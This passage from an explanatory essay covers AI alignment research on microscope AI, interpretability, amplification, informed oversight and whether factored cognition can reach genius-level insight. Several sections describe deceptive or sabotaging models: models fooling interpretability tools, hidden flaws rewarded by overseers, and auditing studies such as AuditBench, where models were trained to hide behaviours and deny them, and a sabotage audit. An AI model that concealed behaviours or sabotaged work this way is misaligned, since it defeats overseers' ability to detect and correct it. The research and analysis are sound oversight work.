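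Nobody has measured this curve. The rising part generalises from a few image-recognition networks, and the rest is a guess. Filan, in a later review of the post, called the evidence weak. He pointed out that a system can use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its parts. People easily understand each other's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to read them from the wiring of a brain. He also didn't expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale. Olah replied to such doubts that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand image-recognition networks, and researchers had since made a lot of progress.

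The falling part of the curve matters most for microscope AI. If a model has only the concepts that people already have, they can learn little from it beyond new facts in familiar terms. Olah said he could only speculate wildly about where AlphaGo Zero might sit on the curve, but he thought it must have abstractions that human Go players lack, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. In his view, useful concepts past human level get gradually harder to learn rather than suddenly becoming incomprehensible.

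### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as a conjecture. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts a machine can use and $C_H$ the set that people understand. Concepts in $C_M$ but outside $C_H$ are unfamiliar. People could learn some of these with time and a good explanation. Alien concepts are unfamiliar concepts that matter to the machine's behaviour but that nobody could ever translate into human terms.

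The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a machine, given enough time and aids such as external memory. The weak principle holds that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both apply only to machines within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. They claim that interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak principle were false, but they offer no arguments that either principle is true.

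The two stages of microscope AI require different amounts of optimism about how well people can understand a model. Finding useful knowledge requires very little, since one new concept that helps doctors predict a disease is worth having even if the rest of the model stays obscure. Checking that a model does no optimisation requires much more, because even if people understood 95% of its behaviour, the optimisation could be in the other 5%.

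### Three ways to extract knowledge

The safety argument applies most fully when people read the model's internals. To find out whether a network represents formal speech, for example, researchers look for a pattern of activity that accompanies it. Because correlation alone isn't enough, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting work by Jacqueline Harding, add that removing the pattern should make the model worse at its task, and that inserting it while the model processes an informal sentence should make the model treat the sentence as formal. The model doesn't have to explain itself for any of this, so it hasn't been trained to give persuasive explanations.

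That advantage disappears if developers train the model on what their tools show. Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained to look right in an interpretability interface might learn to fool the people using it. Other dangers remain even when developers only read the model's internals. Byrnes half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging it up to inspect it, but noted that an ambitious system could still leave booby traps on its hard drive. A more ordinary obstacle is skill. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that most scientists can't use microscope AI yet, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

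Training the model to answer questions about what it knows would be much easier. The linguist could ask it when speakers use informal language. People would still make the decisions, and could test an answer before relying on it. But people would reward the answers they believe, which is the problem that research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to solve. Training would then reward the model for its effect on a person, which the safety argument was supposed to rule out.

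The commenter Gurkenglas wrote that question-answering systems need some incentive to give useful answers, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand." Another commenter, Ofer, replied that a microscope also learns by being scored, for instance on how well it predicts the next word. He thought a microscope differs mainly in how people use the model after training, so developers must still make sure that the training itself is safe. He seems right, so promising not to use a model's outputs does little to protect the people who train it.

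The model could also teach people interactively. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a language model holds a long conversation with a user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and adjusts its explanations accordingly. The user gradually comes to understand the model better. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

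The main example is a chess tutor built on AlphaZero. Suppose a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor would introduce a concept that no human player has, give it a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. The player could ask questions along the way. This might let the player learn concepts so unfamiliar that a direct description of the network would mean nothing to them. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment that tests the method.

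Interactive teaching gives up the most safety. Byrnes wanted a model that never considers the effects of its outputs, but a good teacher has to predict how each explanation will change what the student thinks. The same ability would help a model mislead the student. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses, such as checking for deception. In 2025 they thought most advanced models were still cooperative enough for people to learn from. Students can still test some lessons. A chess player can try a new idea in a game, but few people could run a comparable test on a lesson about economic policy.

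They also suggest combining teaching with inspection: researchers would change parts of the network while the model explains what has happened. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the evidence from its internals. This restores some of the protection lost by relying on conversation, but only as far as researchers can interpret those internals without the model's help.

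### Learning without human-sized steps

A predictor can learn a pattern that nobody knows how to divide into steps. All three methods share this advantage over IDA, in which H must already have some idea of how to split up a problem, and it doesn't depend on how people extract the knowledge. The font network learned from examples how to make letters bolder, while Carter and Nielsen thought that writing out all the designers' rules in a conventional program would take immense work.

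Extracting knowledge from a trained model could matter even more in science. Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability notes that conventional ways of finding patterns in data are influenced by what people already believe, usually assume linear relationships, and can't handle huge datasets that mix text, images and measurements. Neural networks can learn from such data without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. People still have to follow the resulting explanation, but understanding a discovery is often easier than making it.

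In a comment on *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes listed three requirements for getting beyond what people know. Training has to push the model to understand the world better than people do, the model has to be capable of it, and the interface has to let people extract what is new. He was fairly confident of all three. The interface requirement looks the weakest, because better prediction scores can show that a model has learned more, but not whether people can understand what it learned.

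### Olah's own ranking

Olah listed four ways in which interpretability could make AI safer, in order of importance, and put microscopes last. The first was auditing, in which developers inspect a model before release and start again if it has learned something dangerous. His team practised this with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another tried to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. The change might, for example, make the network classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. The second way was to design models deliberately, based on how they work, and the third was to give feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

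He expected agents to be more competitive than microscopes, but he still had some hope that the field of machine learning might come to value understanding over benchmark scores. Hubinger's post describes another possibility, in which interpretability tools become very good and the largest group of AI developers has a strong lead over the next. That group could possibly use only microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents.

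## The case for combining the two routes

Each route might provide something the other lacks, and several researchers have proposed ways to combine them. The safety argument for IDA assumes that developers can find out why a model acted as it did, which may require interpreting its internals. Microscope AI depends on someone being able to interpret an entire network, which may be more work than people could do without a large team of AI assistants.

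### Informed oversight

A team can be much more capable than a model and still not know everything the model knows. Suppose a company asks a model to create an encryption key. The model picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them. Anyone who has the two primes can read the company's messages, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If the model picked the primes by a method it could repeat later, it could generate them again and read the messages. A team that sees only the finished key can't tell it from a safe one.

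Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment ideas, gives a general version of the problem. A strong overseer, B, cares about U, a measure of how good each action is. A weaker model, A, produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). Seeking reward leads A to do what B wants if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict B's mistakes. One way to write the condition is

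$$E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that } A \text{ might choose}$$

where $E_A$ is what A expects, given everything it knows.

The encryption key example violates this condition. Suppose a safe key is worth 10 to the company and a compromised one is worth −100. The team thinks 1% of such keys are compromised, so it gives every key a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The model has the information to tell which kind it has made, but its reward is 8.9 either way. If the repeatable recipe were slightly faster, and speed earned a little extra reward, training would favour compromised keys.

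An obvious remedy, which *Informed oversight* also considers, is to let B see A's thought processes as well as its action. B would then have all the information A has, but only if B understood something about how A's mind works, so this remedy amounts to knowledge extraction. Christiano describes the requirement as working out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, which is less than understanding the whole network. For example, the team has to learn that the model could repeat its recipe, but not how the model multiplies.

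Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him informed oversight was impossible. He suggested solving the problem by sharing weights, the numbers that training adjusts, between the model that acts and a second model that explains. The explainer would then already use the same internal concepts as the acting model and would mainly have to learn to put them into words, whereas an outside explainer would have to decipher the acting model's internals from scratch.

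The model also needs a reason to explain its actions. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a scheme in which the model chooses an action and an explanation together, and earns the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. These two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose the overseer would rate a plan with a hidden flaw at 10 and an honest plan at 5. If a full explanation earns a bonus of 3, the honest plan scores 8, while the flawed plan scores 10 with no explanation. The bonus would have to exceed 5 to favor the honest plan, and nobody can set it correctly without knowing how much better the flawed plan looks than it is.

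### A planner and a supervisor in one network

In December 2022 Christiano discussed a fuller design with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company. Its planner and supervisor are two "heads" of one network, meaning separate outputs on a shared body. The planner proposes actions, and people reward it based on the consequences they expect. The supervisor helps them predict those consequences by answering questions, such as how turning on a certain machine will affect a room's temperature. People reward the supervisor for answers they judge accurate, and it helps them make that judgment too. Both heads see the same data, including the results of any tool the planner uses.

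Suppose the planner recommends running the machine all week. The shared body has learned from old sensor logs that a fan tends to fail after three days and that the room then overheats. If the supervisor mentions the fan, people give the plan a low reward, and training moves the planner away from plans like it. If the supervisor answers that the temperature will stay the same, people approve, and the planner earns full reward for a plan the network had enough information to reject. Over many cases, training would favour plans whose faults the supervisor doesn't mention.

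Christiano replies that training also adjusts the supervisor. The fact about the fan is already in the shared body, so the supervisor can always report it. Training should settle on a different answer only if that answer scores better, so the supervisor's answers should become at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs. This argument works for the fan because somebody will eventually read a thermometer. But for questions that nobody can check, people can still reward only the answers they believe. Christiano told Alfour that his work focused on this case, where the planner implicitly understands something and the supervisor doesn't use it.

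Alfour also worried that the planner might learn to plan years ahead while the supervisor could still judge plans only up to a day ahead. Christiano asked what could improve the planner's foresight without also improving the supervisor's. Alfour suggested experience. For example, the planner might look up ten teaching methods online, try them all, and find that only the last one works. But the supervisor would see the same ten results. Christiano seems right that the design gives both heads access to the same knowledge, so the supervisor could answer correctly, but it still might not.

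### Amplified interpretability

Extraction needs amplification partly because there may be too much for people to read unaided. If a network had a billion features and a person spent one minute on each, reading them all would take more than 8,000 working years. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

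Olah expects interpretability to decline once models pass human level, because they will use concepts that no human has. Adding more human readers wouldn't solve this. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggests that the expected decline comes from assuming a human reader. He thinks interpretability could plausibly keep improving, or level off at some high level, if an amplified overseer did the reading.

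He doesn't explain why, but one reason could be that in IDA, the team that reads A[n+1] consists mostly of copies of A[n], which is only slightly less capable. A concept that is alien to people may be familiar to A[n], or a small step beyond what it knows. The team could also save work with model diffing, a method Olah's group was developing to compare two models in terms of high-level concepts. If a round of training changed 1% of a billion features, the team would have ten million to examine. Hubinger thought this could let an overseer follow how a model changes throughout training. He also thought that rewarding the model for being transparent to an amplified overseer could help a lot with informed oversight.

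No experiment has tested this combination with superhuman concepts. Extraction would also give people a summary from readers they trust instead of their own understanding of the network, so the readers' alignment would matter as much as their skill.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano also proposed imitative generalisation, which searches directly for knowledge in a form that people can use, so they don't have to decipher a finished network. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains it using pictures of dogs as an example.

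Suppose people have a set of pictures, D, labelled by breed, and want to label a new set. They have never learned to recognise a husky. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in the new set are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. That rule works perfectly on D and fails on grass. Imitative generalisation would proceed as follows:

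1. People judge how plausible various written hypotheses are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People use a given hypothesis to label pictures, and a second model learns to predict the labels they would choose.
3. A computer uses both models to search for the hypothesis z* that is plausible to people and also leads them to the correct labels on D.
4. People use z* to label some of the new pictures, and a third model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

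The search in the third step looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how probable people find hypothesis z before seeing the data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would give to label y for picture x if they believed z. Suppose "a husky has snow under it" and "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" both fit D equally well, so the second term is −5 for each. If people give the snow rule a probability of one in a million and the wolf rule one in a hundred, the totals are −18.8 and −9.6. The wolf rule wins, and it also works on grass.

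For harder subjects, such as economic forecasts, z might be as long as a library. People would then need an amplified team to judge and apply it. Barnes thinks z would also make IDA much more competitive. Without it, a team that wanted to use everything in a huge dataset might have to go through all of it again for each question.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words, so z could instead be a neural network with written labels, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". But the network would fit D just as well if a snow detector were wrongly labelled a "husky detector". People would have to notice that it responds to snow and gets no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur, and judge the labelled network implausible. This again requires interpretability, although the search now favours networks that people can understand.

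The method has an advantage over asking a model to explain its predictions, because nothing forces such an explanation to match the model's actual reasoning, whereas z scores well only if people can make good predictions with it. One critic objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims, let alone thousands of interdependent ones. The reply was that an amplified team would do better, and that it would only need to judge whether a small change makes z more or less plausible. But nobody has found a form for z that holds everything a network could learn and that people can still use. Barnes calls the idea more a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on learning the prior* treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

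### AI systems that read and audit other models

Researchers have begun to build parts of the combination. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained something close to Christiano's explainer, which they present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model takes an activation, the list of numbers a network produces at one point in its processing, and describes it in words. Nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that a second copy instead tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and that training rewards descriptions that make this possible.

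This avoids rewarding explanations for convincing people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible and, by their measures, became more informative during training. But a good reconstruction shows only that the second copy can use the description. The two copies could come to use a word in a way that would mislead a human reader.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests such explainers on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The explainers were trained only on the original versions of these models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. A common objection to explainers is that they may just rewrite the text the model is processing and ignore the activation. An explainer can't copy a word that the model never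 writes, but it might guess "moon" from hints about tides.

Other systems carry out whole investigations. InterpAgent, introduced in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), proposes an explanation for a feature, tests it by experiment and revises it. Such agents are hard to evaluate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent that analysed small circuits inside language models seemed about as good as human experts, but closer examination showed that its agreement with them had hidden deeper problems. For a superhuman concept, there would be no expert explanation to compare with the agent's.

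Auditing agents look for bad behaviour in a whole model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in 2025, reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Another agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 runs. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

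It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. Tools that read or altered the target's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier targets, but one that pushed the target's activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

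Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often failed to help the investigator even when they revealed useful evidence on their own. The investigator used them too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. So better extraction may achieve little without an investigator that is better at interpreting the evidence.

Human review greatly improved an automated audit in a blind test at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher judged all five models correctly, while the agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

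The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes into averages and a summary. An IDA team could fail in the same way, reaching a wrong overall answer even though its members answered correctly. The test may also have been easier than a real audit, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

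Concealment seems to make auditing much harder. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases about race, gender or age that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. Its success correlated strongly (ρ = 0.79) with how often the models put the bias into words, and the pattern was similar when the agent had interpretability tools. The tools therefore did not yet make up for a model's failure to state its bias, which is the situation where they are most needed for informed oversight.

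### Could the combination fail in both ways?

A combined method might inherit the weaknesses of both routes. If the readers are misaligned, people can't trust what they report about the network. If the readers are aligned but miss something, the team may reward a hidden flaw or approve a long argument whose error nobody can locate. If amplification and extraction each had an independent 80% chance of working, and safety required both, the combination would have only a 64% chance.

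That calculation assumes neither part can make up for the other's failures. Suppose instead that the team misses 20% of flaws when it checks behaviour and 20% when it reads internals. If these mistakes were independent, the two checks together would miss only 4% of flaws. The real figure could be as high as 20%, since copies of one model may overlook the same flaw both times. Developers could reduce the overlap by including people and differently trained models among the readers. In the sabotage test, the researcher caught two models that the agent's summaries had missed, which gives some support for this.

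Christiano also argued that developers can find out early whether the parts work. They can test methods that require understanding a model's internals on models that aren't yet dangerous, and they can prefer methods that have no particular reason to fail just when models become dangerous. Alfour doubted that success in the laboratory would carry over. He expected models to keep notes online and rely on outside tools, so interpretability tools would miss some of the important thinking. Christiano agreed that a model with even a pencil and paper could think in ways that the network alone could not. He answered that people and the supervisor would judge the planner's use of a tool before it happened, so a plan to build or join a larger system would have to pass the same review as any other plan.

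## Can many ordinary reasoners reach genius-level insight?

A team can oversee a superhuman model only if it can eventually work out whatever the model has worked out. IDA's first team is a person and some models that are no smarter than people. IDA's success therefore depends on universality, the supposed ability of a reasoner to reach any conclusion given enough time, memory and copies of itself. If some ideas can only come from a genius, IDA would stall at a level that directly trained models might pass.

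### Fermat's last theorem in two billion years

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* claims that every difficult and creative insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones. Work on a hard mathematics problem, for example, can be split into listing possible approaches and trying each one. Listing approaches can be split further into picking out features of the problem and asking whether a solved problem shares them. Christiano thinks most people above some level of intelligence are universal reasoners, but doubts that chimpanzees are.

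Zhu's illustration is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Could a person with an IQ of 120, who knew nothing beyond arithmetic, prove it alone? Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years. He then supposes that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first makes in one, and that the same holds for the steps from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. The total is

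$$2{,}000 \times 100^3 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}$$

People find the conclusion hard to believe, he says, because they have poor intuitions about what two billion years of thought could achieve.

Nobody has measured the exchange rate of 100. At a rate of 10 the answer would be two million years, and at 1,000 it would be two trillion. Either figure is compatible with a claim about what is possible in principle, which only needs the rate to be finite at every step. That claim fails if there is some idea that a person with an IQ of 140 would never have, however long they thought. IQ scores can't settle this, because they rank people against each other and don't measure how many hours of one person's thinking equal an hour of another's. The history of mathematics is better evidence, because it shows that a series of ideas leads from counting to Fermat's Last Theorem and that somebody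 was able to find each one. But the most gifted people may have found the hardest ideas in that series.

The calculation also assumes that the work already done is remembered. In IDA the person might work for a day at most, so two billion years becomes about 730 billion one-day shifts, and each worker has to read the earlier workers' notes before adding to them. If a shift lasts s hours and reading takes c hours, the total work grows by a factor of s/(s − c). With an eight-hour shift, four hours of reading doubles the total work and seven hours multiplies it by eight. Once reading takes the full eight hours, progress stops, and adding people doesn't help. Strong HCH gives the copies a shared memory for this reason, though Zhu admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how it would work in detail.

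The time needed also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A million copies could in principle cut two billion years to 2,000, but an insight that depends on an earlier one can't be reached before it. If just 1% of the work had to happen in order, that part alone would take 20 million years, no matter how many copies took part.

Distillation might make this practical. In the doubling scheme described earlier, A[n] stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, so A[40] would stand in for about 1.1 trillion one-day workers, more than the proof requires. Forty rounds could therefore be enough if distillation loses nothing and somebody can arrange the proof as a tree of one-day tasks.

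### Yudkowsky's one-day agents

Yudkowsky doubted that many ordinary reasoners could reach genius-level insight. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, he imagined copies of a bright agent that each run for one day. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic and reaches algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

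He chose the example because the idea has no simple everyday metaphor. If L is a network's error and θ its parameters, the gradient, ∇L, gives the slope of the error in each direction. The Hessian, ∇²L, describes how that slope itself changes, and would help training take better steps. But for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes them down. It needs only the Hessian's effect on one direction, v, which it can estimate from two gradients a small distance ε apart:

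$$\nabla^2 L(\theta)\,v \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Someone who knows calculus can follow this in a few minutes. Yudkowsky thought that no metaphor would let a person without calculus use the idea in an engineering design, and that even if such a metaphor existed, that person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Many ordinary reasoners can reach genius-level insight in a trivial sense, because strong HCH can carry out any computation. Its agents could follow written instructions that add up to a program that understands calculus. Yudkowsky compared such agents to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer. The system would have an insight that none of its members had, and their good intentions couldn't guide a design they didn't understand.

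This is a serious problem for the FAQ's definition, which calls a reasoner universal if it can implement arbitrary Turing machines by reflection. A patient clerk can meet that standard without understanding anything. IDA has a much stronger requirement, that ordinary reasoners can reach the insight through steps whose purpose they understand well enough to notice errors.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could unknowingly carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if it can add capability some other way. He thought his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He proposed to settle it by experiment, on simple tasks where they expected different results. He believed amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, but he didn't plan to test that example because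 inventing algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time.

Yudkowsky's other example was a Go-playing network that improves its move a little each time it processes the position again. Someone trains a second network to directly produce the state that the first reaches after 100 passes, then runs the second for another 200 passes, and so on. This resembles amplification and distillation, but if the original network's play levels off, so will its successors'. Suppose its moves start at a strength of 50 and approach 70 with more passes. Distillation might let the next network start at 65, but further passes would still take it only to 70. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because the rules of Go determined who had won each game, whereas the imagined network has only its own evaluations as a guide.

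Christiano conceded that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but replied that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. This is the universality claim again, so it restates the disagreement without resolving it. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

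### Ramanujan's street

Zhu later raised a related doubt of his own in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes he couldn't explain.

In one story, a street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. This condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. A patient person with no special talent could try all 451 possible values of n and find that n = 288 and x = 204.

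Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. The equation can be rewritten as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so the ratio of 2n + 1 to 2x is very close to √2. Every second approximation from the continued fraction for √2 gives a solution, such as 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The fraction 577/408 gives the street with 288 houses. When asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction.

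Trying every street works because there are few streets and each is easy to check. But if each of a proof's 50 steps offers ten plausible ways to continue, there are 10⁵⁰ routes. Every step of the successful route may be easy to follow, yet finding that route could take a genius. Zhu thought explicit step-by-step reasoning was adequate for checking Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have confirmed. But he saw no reason to expect that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

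IDA may need many ordinary reasoners to reach genius-level insight together. If a company built a theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did, a fully informed overseer would have to know whatever the prover's reasoning gave grounds to believe. Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, find out why its methods work, and then reason in the same way. He worried that this could take far more computation than running the prover. If understanding N steps of its reasoning took N² steps, an overseer would need a trillion steps to understand a million.

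The discussion that followed suggested a partial solution, letting the team use an intuition simply because it works. If the prover has been right about a thousand claims that the team could check, the team has some reason to trust it on the next, as people would trust a gifted colleague. This approach fails when the same intuitions have other implications that nobody can check, or when the prover gives true answers only to earn trust that it plans to exploit later.

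### Skills that people can't put into words

Many ordinary skills have the same character as Ramanujan's insight, though they don't require genius. The FAQ gives three examples, ordered from easiest to hardest to split up. Go is fairly easy, because a team can search the tree of possible moves. Recognizing images is harder, but people can name many of the features they look for, such as ears or whiskers, and each copy can examine one. Translation is harder still, because good translators know far more than they can explain.

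When two characters in an English novel call each other "you", a French translator has to choose between the formal "vous" and the familiar "tu", and decide on which page the characters switch. The choice depends on hints scattered over several chapters, so if each copy in a team sees one sentence, none of them has enough information to make it. They could pass notes about the relationship up the tree, but someone would first have to know which hints to note, and translators mostly learn that by reading, without ever forming a rule.

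Zhu reports Christiano's view that at some point the team would probably have to rely on a brute statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y, without breaking it down further. This is a large concession, because a model trained on millions of translated sentences is very good at finding such regularities without anyone having to state them. Where a skill consists mostly of them, the amplified team would depend on direct training for its ability and could offer only a track record as evidence for its results.

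Giving each worker a larger piece would help, since a person who reads the entire novel can use everything they know about tone. But larger pieces take more time, give a misleading text more opportunity to influence the reader, and weaken the claim that many small contributions can replace one mind that sees the whole.

Wei Dai extended the worry to alignment in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, using translation as an analogy. People have an unspoken sense of what it means to be helpful and keep a user in control, much as translators have an unspoken sense of tone. If splitting a task into small pieces loses the translator's knowledge, it could also lose this sense of how to be helpful and keep the user in control.

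### Wentworth's case against factorisation

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the general assumption that people can factor problems, meaning split them into parts that others can solve separately. Although he called his post a rant and warned that it conveyed one-sided intuitions rather than his considered view, its argument is substantial.

Wentworth started by observing that HCH is an infinitely large bureaucracy. Its defenders say that the copies, unlike the staff of a real bureaucracy, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help. He thinks their organisations fail because coordination is scarce, and so are people who can define a clean boundary between two pieces of work.

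Wentworth's main evidence was economic. A business owner knows what they want from a contract, and a lawyer knows contract law. If people were good at breaking problems into parts, the two of them together would do as well as an owner who was also a lawyer. Wentworth expected the person with both kinds of knowledge to write a much better contract, and said he had seen the same with software designers who could code. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this kind of problem, but he knew of no general solution.

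He accepted that some problems factor well, as markets and production lines show. But a plan to align AI by factorisation has to split every subproblem it meets, and it could fail if even one can't be split. If 95% of subproblems can be split and a plan depends on 40 of them, the chance that all 40 can be split is about 13%, assuming they are independent and nobody finds a workaround.

One commenter, who had worked on laser hardware, described why the splits go wrong. A team of ten can design a better device than any of its members could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to understand much of each other's work. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, which a person who has been told only about the laser will never propose. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a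 tenth of the time on it.

Wei Dai, though himself fairly sceptical about HCH, wasn't convinced. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that members want different things. HCH consists of copies of one person, who share the same goals, and it can assign any number of them to the tedious work of coordinating. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour still wouldn't be enough.

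Wentworth replied that even people with the same goals lack information about each other's work. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe. They did much better once everyone paid the house a fee for each unit of infection risk they took, because the price gave them information that long discussions had not.

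Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave what seems to be the best reply. A human organisation must train every new member in its procedures, so a sophisticated procedure requires more training as the organisation grows. A team of AI copies needs that training only once, because a single model can learn the procedure and every copy then has it. The team could therefore use far more elaborate ways of working than any company does. Wentworth accepted the point, but said that if so much depended on it, proposals should feature it prominently and people should test it soon. Shah also argued that 100 rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might use strategies that no human organisation can. This did not persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies generally get worse as they grow and he saw no particular reason to expect the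 trend to reverse.

The analogy with companies is weaker evidence than Wentworth suggested, because so many features of companies come from turnover, pay and differing interests. But it does put the burden on people who believe in factorisation to show that it works, and his laser and contract cases show where it would fail, at the boundaries between pieces of a problem. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the physical world, and he thought a team of copies would do better if it could run experiments.

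### Tests with people

Ought, the non-profit that Zhu mentioned in his FAQ, set out to gather this kind of evidence. *Factored Cognition*, the transcript of a May 2018 talk, presents Ought's main project, which is named after the general idea of solving a hard problem through many small pieces of work, each done with little view of the whole.

That autumn Ought ran a relay in which each volunteer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had never seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler and required both mathematical insight and a working program. One problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

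103 programmers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person working without a break. But the work was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought concluded that the method was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but noted that it hadn't made a rigorous comparison.

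One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire ten minutes reading. The same participant made good progress when the previous player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is the s/(s − c) problem from the Fermat example, observed in practice. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed partly because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. Nobody could find the error in ten minutes, though a single programmer might have found it with one more hour.

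Wentworth took the relay as confirmation. Shah had also expected it to go badly on the harder problems, but he thought the players would have done much better with 30 minutes each. Ten minutes is an extreme limit, and the players had no chance to develop and practise a shared method, which copies of one model could do. The relay is good evidence that factorisation doesn't come naturally to people, but we can learn little from it about what a practised team could achieve.

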